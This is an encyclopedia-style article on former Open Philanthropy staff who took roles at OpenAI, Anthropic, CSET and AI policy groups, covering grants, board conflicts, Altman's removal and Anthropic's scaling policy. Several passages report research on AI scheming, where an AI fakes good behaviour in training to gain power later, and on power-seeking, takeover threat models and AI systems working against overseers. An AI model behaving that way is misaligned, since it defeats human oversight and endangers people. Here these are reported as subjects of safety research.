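# Open Philanthropy alumni in AI labs, safety groups and government

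## What Open Philanthropy was and who counts as an alumnus

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation that advised Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on where to give their money. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. *Holden Karnofsky*, the Berkman Klein Center's short biography of one of the organisation's founders, ranks it among the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, through either misuse or loss of human control. Several people who chose the organisation's AI grants or wrote its AI research later took jobs at AI companies, at research groups and in public policy. A few sat on the boards of AI companies while still on its staff.

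### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

The organisation began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In 2011 Tuna and Moskovitz asked GiveWell for advice while setting up their foundation, Good Ventures. This led to GiveWell Labs, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly in global health, while GiveWell Labs could look at any cause anywhere. In 2013 GiveWell Labs began exploring global catastrophic risks. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and dropped the word "Project" in late 2019.

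Open Philanthropy was legally part of GiveWell until 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained the split partly as a matter of reputation, because GiveWell was known for careful, uncontroversial recommendations while Open Philanthropy made far more debatable bets. Becoming a limited liability company also left it free to recommend investments and possibly political contributions. The company employed the staff, while the money generally came from Good Ventures or from donor-advised funds. This history explains why Mathews and Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, date the founding to 2017, the year of independence, rather than earlier.

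The latest name reflects a wider set of donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz remain by far the largest donors.

The organisation had directed nearly $1 billion in grants by late 2019 and more than $4 billion by mid-2025. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 alone, according to chief executive Alexander Berger in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Much of this money has nothing to do with AI. The newest large commitment, announced on 30 November, brings the total promised to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

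AI giving has grown faster than the total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) at these levels:

| Period | Committed |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| 2026, full year | on track for over $1 billion |

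So one month of 2026 matched the whole of 2025. In March 2026, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Karnofsky and the organisation's best-known AI researchers had all left before giving reached this scale.

### Choosing grants and investigating worldviews

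Staff who worked on AI did two different jobs. One was choosing grants, which could take a lot of work. In 2016 the organisation considered funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety. Nick Beckstead, a program officer, led the investigation, and his colleague Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. MIRI submitted five papers and results. Four outside technical advisers divided the reviewing among themselves, and seven professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Staff and advisers then spent a day comparing impressions.

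Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI had made limited progress and that its main line of research had little potential to reduce the risk. It still recommended $500,000, partly because it was unsure of this assessment and partly to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the problem. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

The process is much quicker now. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute.

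Open Philanthropy's other job was to research the beliefs behind its grants. Spending heavily on AI risk in 2016 or 2019 made sense only if very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon and might be dangerous, and neither claim was easy to check. Open Philanthropy therefore set up a "worldview investigations" team. Joe Carlsmith, who joined full time at the start of 2019 and eventually led the team, describes its aims in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). The team wanted thoughtful readers who did not trust the staff or their advisers to be able to follow the reasoning, and either come to agree with it or point out the mistake. Its model was GiveWell's public analyses of anti-malarial bednets. The team knew that most of its audience would never read the work that closely, but thought it was worth doing anyway.

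Carlsmith recalls an early summary of the hypotheses being investigated: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He matches each part to specific reports.

Three reports addressed "AI soon", the question of when advanced AI might be developed. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report (2020) estimated how much computing power it might take to train a model that could do the hardest and most consequential human tasks, and how better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets would affect when a company or government could afford it. Carlsmith's report of the same year used four methods to estimate how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors" (2021) set aside the technical details of AI and looked at how other technologies had developed, and at how growing inputs such as researcher time and computing power might speed up AI development.

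"AI fast" concerned the speed of the transition once it began. Davidson (2023) asked how many years would separate AI that can easily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks from AI that can take over all of them. He answered with a model built around computing power.

"AI big" was about economic effects. The richest economies have grown at about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson (2021) found it plausible that growth could be ten times faster by 2100 if AI replaced human workers in most jobs. He published the report with economists' reviews, some of them sceptical, and his exchanges with the reviewers. David Roodman contributed a model of long-run economic output.

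The "AI bad" reports dealt with different threats. Carlsmith examined whether highly intelligent systems would seek power over people. In a later report (2023), he discussed "scheming", in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training to gain power afterwards, and called it a "disturbingly plausible outcome". Cotra (2022) argued that AI takeover was more likely than not if companies race to train the most powerful systems they can and use what she considered the most straightforward method. Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, with Rose Hadshar, studied the danger that a small group of people could use AI to carry out a coup.

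In an October 2024 guide to its staff's writing on AI, Open Philanthropy said that it had no institutional view on the subject and that its program staff often disagreed. Cotra's and Carlsmith's conclusions were therefore not official positions. But their research still mattered to the organization, because the team existed to examine the beliefs that drove the choice of which causes to fund.

Some people also did both jobs. Cotra started making grants in November 2022 and was for a time the only employee focused mainly on funding technical safety research. Karnofsky ran the organisation while writing the long "Most Important Century" series of essays, which drew on the team's reports.

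Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left in 2025. Berger was sorry to lose them, but thought it a good sign that more places could now host such work, including the research organisation Forethought and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. He felt short of researchers who could turn big-picture ideas into plans for grants.

### Employees, advisers and people with outside posts

An alumnus is a former member of staff, such as Karnofsky, Cotra, Davidson or Carlsmith. Outside experts who advised the organisation while working elsewhere are not alumni, nor are employees who held a post at an AI company while still on Open Philanthropy's staff, though both groups are easily mistaken for alumni.

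Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was an adviser. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its first published look at the cause, listed him as a "scientific advisor" and a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab. He had joined Karnofsky and another adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, at a 2013 meeting with MIRI about its strategy. By September 2016, when MIRI (2016) named the funder's four technical advisers, Amodei had moved to OpenAI. The other three were Christopher Olah at Google Brain, Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) still described Amodei as a technical adviser, and by then Christiano was at OpenAI too. Amodei's documented advisory role runs from 2015 to March 2017, and he had another employer throughout. He left OpenAI in late 2020 to co-found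 Anthropic.

Amodei still played a significant part in Open Philanthropy's work on AI. For the 2015 investigation, he had many informal conversations with staff about the future of AI and helped them judge the credentials of scientists who had signed an open letter on AI research priorities. He also suggested that one of the most serious and least studied risks was a state's use of AI to run its military strategy, which could upset nuclear deterrence. Open Philanthropy had him review and approve the passages that drew on his views about surveillance and geopolitics. A year later, he was one of the reviewers in the MIRI case.

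The $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 is the awkward case. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria for a close partnership with an AI developer, and based this judgement largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but the conflict of interest remained.

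Mathews and Goldman report that Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant and stayed until 2021, while still leading Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker who is still on the staff, sat on Anthropic's board for a time.

These distinctions matter most for conflicts of interest. An employee who sits on a company's board can influence both grants and the company's decisions. An adviser can influence a grant, but the staff decide. Someone who has left has no formal say over grants unless they keep another role, and the concern is more about loyalties and old friendships. Karnofsky has held more than one of these positions, which is one reason accounts of his career get muddled.

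### Why Karnofsky left

His exit took about three years. The founders had been discussing since 2018 how the organisation might run without him. In 2021 Berger became co-chief executive and took charge of more than half of the staff and the giving.

On 8 March 2023 Karnofsky began a leave of absence to try working directly on AI safety. He planned to start with safety standards, meaning commitments by AI labs not to build or deploy systems that testing shows to be too risky. One reason for the move was that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world drastically, might arrive within the decade. He put the odds at no better than even but found that uncomfortably high, and he thought he might do more good through direct work than through grantmaking. The other reason was that he had always wanted to help build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely.

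Karnofsky stayed at Open Philanthropy at first. In July 2023 he announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that Berger would run the organisation alone and that Karnofsky would become Director of AI Strategy. He wrote that he had considered joining or starting another group, but thought Open Philanthropy was the best place for his safety work "at least for the time being".

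That lasted nine months, until April 2024, when he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Open Philanthropy announced that he would study which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to spot their early warning signs, and what protections they would require. He had been working on much the same questions for the past year.

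Karnofsky's work stayed the same when he moved to Carnegie. He explained that he moved because his job no longer involved much grantmaking, but people could easily assume it did, since he had overseen grants for years. He considered that confusion a significant problem, and he wanted to get away from the power dynamics that come with philanthropy. He also thought the organisation would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions, especially as he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic. Carnegie also appealed to him, above all for its network of foreign-policy experts well outside his usual circles.

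The explanation fits the sequence of events. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the engagement seven years earlier, when Karnofsky was running the whole organisation, so the family tie alone can't account for the timing. Once he had given up the grantmaking, however, staying on the payroll prolonged the appearance of a conflict and gave him little that he could not get elsewhere.

Karnofsky said he would stay on Open Philanthropy's board of directors, at least for a while, so he kept some influence over the funder after leaving its staff. He spent about nine months at Carnegie before joining Anthropic in January 2025.

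## Board seats, a policy centre and a new funder, 2017 to 2024

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Under the terms Open Philanthropy published in March 2017, it would give $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. OpenAI was still a nonprofit at the time.

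Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership than about what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and expected to argue for promising alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that working closely with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable, improve career options for people who wanted to do it, and teach its own staff more about AI.

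Open Philanthropy made the grant this large because it thought that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would be useful in more possible futures than any one line of research. In October 2017, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

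When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI about how to reduce the risks, though it expected that some might arise later.

At the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's conflicts of interest, which were his personal ties to Amodei and Christiano. (Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.) It also listed "informal relationships" between the two staffs as a reason to expect productive communication. These ties made the partnership attractive, but they also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI independently. It did talk to other AI labs and safety groups before deciding.

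Critics objected within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement from a well-known funder of safety work. Open Philanthropy wanted legitimacy too, but expected it to pass from a leading lab to the field of AI safety. The grant could have both effects, and Open Philanthropy had no way to seek legitimacy for the field through it without also lending legitimacy to OpenAI.

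When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four remaining directors, so he was on the board in 2019 when OpenAI restructured to raise capital while staying under its nonprofit's control. Open Philanthropy had committed to yearly informal reviews and a deeper one after three years, to assess whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". That is hard to judge for any single director. Karnofsky later described the seat as a chance to help with governance at a crucial early stage, but his description doesn't show what he changed.

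### Helen Toner and the removal of Sam Altman

Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. She had earlier been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, advising government officials and grantmakers on AI. According to her biography at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, she then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as a research affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. She joined CSET when it opened in 2019. Open Philanthropy had funded the launch with a $55 million grant, and CSET was one of its largest grantees.

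Helen Toner was CSET's director of strategy when she joined OpenAI's board. The announcement mentioned her former work at Open Philanthropy in one sentence (OpenAI, 2021). Altman, the chief executive, praised her understanding of AI "with an emphasis on safety". Unlike Karnofsky, she did not receive her seat as part of a grant.

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, a decision made by four directors: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. In the board's public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work, but gave no examples.

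Staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman was back within a week. Fortune (2023) reported that he returned to a more favourable board, with Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, as chair and the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers as another new member. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on, and Toner resigned. The board had the legal power to fire its chief executive, but it could not uphold the decision once the employees sided with him.

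Toner said little in public about the reasons until May 2024, when she gave a long interview to *The TED AI Show*, a podcast. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports her central charge, that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. Her examples included the following:

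- The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and learned about it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company.
- He repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.
- After Toner co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

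The second and third examples come from the list that Fortune (2024) compiled after the interview. Toner added that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when the dispute over the paper began. She said he had given an innocent-sounding explanation each time they raised a concern, and that it took them years to conclude they could not believe him.

An outside review had finished by the time she spoke. A special committee of the new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It faulted the directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting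 a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI relied on the review when it answered Toner. PYMNTS reported that the company referred questions to a statement by Taylor, who repeated that the old board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety. Taylor and Summers also wrote a reply in the Economist rejecting Toner and McCauley's version of events.

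The review and Toner's account are closer than they sound in that exchange. WilmerHale thought the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. A board can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells it about safety processes, without judging any product to be unsafe. It remains disputed whether Altman deceived the directors, and whether that was reason enough to fire him. The published summary is clearer on the second question than on the first. Toner and McCauley kept to their view when the review ended. They had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024).

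More evidence came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified by video that no single event had led to the firing, but that there had been "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever had since regretted his part in the firing, and had signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he feared the company would fall apart. Altman denied being dishonest.

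Two other witnesses supported parts of Toner's account. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without informing it. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, but Altman appears to have accepted this claim in a later interview, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*. Mira Murati, who stood in as chief executive after the firing, said Altman told different people opposite things. She had still wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

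Dario Amodei, the former Open Philanthropy adviser, had also compiled memos about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes his memos and Sutskever's as a record of alleged deceptions. So the complaint about candour did not come only from outside directors, or only from people who wanted Altman gone. In Musk's lawsuit, the jury found for OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the 2023 board had been right.

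Toner and McCauley argued in the Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had been the best candidate for a company that could govern itself, and concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their conclusion differs greatly from the thinking behind the 2017 grant, which relied on a well-placed director to help a lab make good choices. OpenAI's board agreed that AI needs effective regulation, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

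Toner has since worked on AI policy from outside the labs. In May 2025 she recommended to a House subcommittee stronger security and more transparency around advanced American AI. She succeeded Dewey Murdick on 2 September 2025, becoming CSET's interim executive director. She was still interim when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but CSET had dropped "interim" from her title by August. In a Fortune op-ed that summer, she argued that an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, had exposed a major blind spot in AI policy. She also comments often on competition between the United States and China, which she has followed since her time in Beijing.

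### Nick Beckstead and the FTX Future Fund

Nick Beckstead, who had led the MIRI investigation, left Open Philanthropy to run the FTX Future Fund, a new funder that gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 and came to oversee much of its research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. He became the fund's chief executive in November 2021, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

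The fund launched in February 2022 and hoped to spend at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, more than five times the OpenAI grant, to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. It offered people working on AI risk a large second source of money when Open Philanthropy dominated the field.

The fund lasted less than nine months. In November 2022 FTX could not repay its customers and filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead and the rest of the team resigned together, saying they could no longer do their work or process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business that funded them. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, so the $160 million overstates what grantees received. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

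Beckstead then moved from grantmaking to policy work. *About Me*, a short biography he last updated in February 2025, lists consulting on AI safety and governance and a post as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He had recently founded the Secure AI Project, which he leads. The biography mentions no partner, but a 2026 announcement by the Tom Steyer campaign called him the project's co-founder and chief executive, which confirms the reports that he helped found it.

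A California State Assembly analysis supports the reports about SB 53, listing the Secure AI Project as one of the bill's three sponsors, alongside Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and often helps shape it, but a legislator must introduce it. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025.

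SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. Late amendments to the sponsors' earlier version cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and could instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office.

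Beckstead's group has since asked for more than disclosure. When it endorsed Steyer for governor in 2026, Beckstead cited Steyer's commitment to minimum safety standards and to mandatory safety testing before a product goes on sale.

### Luke Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board

Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while working at Open Philanthropy, where he still works, so he is not an alumnus. He decided to step down from the board to concentrate on his job at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic announced his departure in the same statement that introduced a new director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Plushcap (2024), a site that indexes company blogs, dates the statement to 29 May 2024.

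Anthropic did not say when he joined. Daniela Amodei thanked him for helping the company through its "first phase of growth", which suggests he had been there since its early years.

Nothing indicates that he left Open Philanthropy at any point. In July 2026 he was leading the AI Governance & International Policy team, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). He had previously also run the organisation's grants on American AI policy, and he helped recruit Watney to take them over.

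His board seat created a sharper conflict of interest than most of the alumni's later jobs did. He owed duties to the company as a director while funding AI policy work, which could include support for groups that wanted to regulate it. The conflict ended when he left the board, seven months before Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff.

### Zach Robinson and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Zachary Robinson was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff before he became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2024. At Open Philanthropy, he managed communications and grantmaking teams and looked for new causes in global health and wellbeing, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson*. None of this work was specifically about AI. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, and Anthropic (2026) announced the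 end of his term in January 2026.

The Trust is meant to keep some control of Anthropic in the hands of trustees who have no financial stake in it. They choose their own successors, in consultation with the company, and advise its leaders on the risks and benefits of AI. Their main power is to elect directors, at first a minority of the board and eventually a majority, through a special class of stock that pays them nothing.

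Robinson therefore had a say in who joined the board, though he was not a member himself. During his term the trustees appointed Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Anthropic announced that the trustees' appointment of Vas Narasimhan gave their appointees a majority. By October 2026, however, one of the four seats the trustees controlled was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, holding the tie-breaking vote.

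The trustees have changed as well. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four: Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. A fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become a senior executive at Anthropic, which had announced his appointment as a trustee along with Robinson's departure. Trustees have no financial stake in the company while they serve, but this rule did not prevent Cuéllar from moving directly from the trust to a job there.

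Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public further limits the Trust. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for the sale, the trustees keep the right to elect and remove a majority of directors. But a company owned by the seven co-founders would receive 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Employees would receive a separate class of stock with votes on a few limited questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

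## The moves to Anthropic and the argument over them

Three alumni joined Anthropic: Catherine Olsson in 2021, Karnofsky in January 2025 and Carlsmith in November 2025. Olsson returned to technical research. Karnofsky and Carlsmith helped write the documents that govern how the company and its models behave.

### Olsson and Karnofsky

At Open Philanthropy, Olsson worked on grants for technical AI safety research. She had joined Anthropic by December 2021, when one of its early papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, listed her as an author. In 2022 she was the lead author of a paper on "induction heads", small parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Her team found that they form quite suddenly during training, just as the model gets much better at using the earlier part of a text. When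 Olsson joined, Anthropic had no product on sale and no scaling policy, so she faced a different decision from Karnofsky and Carlsmith.

Anthropic hired Karnofsky without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman reported the hire in February 2025, after he changed his LinkedIn profile. The company told them that he was a member of the technical staff, reported to chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and safety planning for highly advanced AI.

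The Fortune article was mostly about Karnofsky's marriage. Once he joined Anthropic, he, his wife Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario all had influential jobs there. Karnofsky reports to Kaplan, which puts some distance between him and his relatives. But Kaplan is a co-founder too, and the RSP limits the company that they all run.

### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic released the first RSP in September 2023, sixteen months before Karnofsky arrived. It was built on if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way, such as by giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have certain protections in place or pause.

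Anthropic (2026) published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky led its development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3 abandoned several earlier commitments, including Anthropic's promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, which was the commitment outsiders cared about most. The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic's own plans now appear as goals on a public roadmap.

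Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it slowed down to put protections in place and its rivals did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause.

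The argument about incentives is the better of the two. A safety policy does little good if it rewards a company for underestimating the dangers of its own models. But version 3 solves this by reducing the consequences of admitting that a model is dangerous, so Anthropic can now admit it and carry on. The argument about competition is harder to accept, because every company can use it, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Karnofsky addressed this worry when he defended the change. He also discussed whether regulators would now take companies' promises less seriously, and why Anthropic could not have waited longer.

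In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get a different impression.

Some critics had got that impression from Anthropic's own employees. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk post, one commenter recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, staff had called the RSP an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent. Another commenter disagreed, because Karnofsky had written *If-Then Commitments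 for AI Risk Reduction*, a report promoting the kind of rule that version 3 weakened.

Karnofsky's defence answers the charge that Anthropic broke the letter of its policy, but not the complaint about what its staff told people. He is poorly placed to account for those conversations. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay from 2026, notes that he was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments and now thinks the whole strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

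Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and asked readers to remember that he had called it empty. In the LessWrong comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader was willing to credit him but wanted to see where he had said so in advance.

Karnofsky's view of pausing was fairly clear before version 3 came out. When the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked him what capabilities would make Anthropic halt development, Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that capabilities alone would not decide it. He would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop, or people might laugh at the "safety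 doomers" and carry on racing. He did not think he could define the threshold in advance. Version 3 is much closer to this view than the if-then rules were, and it leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever is in charge.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and describes the company's confidence as moderate. Anthropic reported that it had reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards. The goal was specific and Anthropic met it early, but Anthropic also chose the goal and judged the result, and the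 goal concerned misuse by people rather than loss of control over the model.

### Carlsmith and Claude's constitution

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy on 31 October 2025 and started at Anthropic in mid-November. His job was to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have.

Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. According to its credits, Amanda Askell was the primary author and wrote most of the text. Two Open Philanthropy alumni also contributed. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and had a core role in revising the document, while Karnofsky gave feedback on drafts and coordinated support within the company. The credits also list Kaplan and Christopher Olah, the former Open Philanthropy adviser.

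Carlsmith had doubts about how much this kind of work could reduce the risk. He thought most of the existential danger might come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much. One version of this objection is that a rule against taking over the world is easy to write, but it is much harder to build a system that reliably follows it. A second version is that a watertight rule is also hard to write, but developers are on course to fail first at making systems obey. He gave both some weight but had more sympathy for the first.

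He still thought the job was worth trying. Models with increasingly superhuman abilities would raise technical and philosophical problems nobody had faced before, and he considered himself unusually well suited to working on them. He was also nearing the end of a series of essays on how to solve alignment. His plan was rather abstract, and he wanted to find out what it was missing by working with the people most likely to carry it out.

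### Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite believing that the technology it and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it. He wrote that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

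He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. The best one he could think of was to get lucky or to get AI to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that controlling superintelligence doesn't require major scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to rely on weaker AI systems to make those advances very quickly. The work would become harder and harder to check, and some of the systems might be working against them. Writing the plan out in detail had made him more pessimistic.

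He concludes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not justify building it now. The only reason he finds viable for building it now is that somebody else will do so anyway. His case for Anthropic would fail if the other developers would stop when Anthropic did. He considers this possibility in a footnote and rejects it, because some of the other developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does.

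From there he argues that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading AI company can study the most advanced models directly, publish evidence of alarming behaviour, set an example for the industry and lobby for suitable regulation. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its competitors would, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He cautions, though, that without Anthropic its employees would all be doing something else, perhaps something more useful. He is also wary of any argument that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

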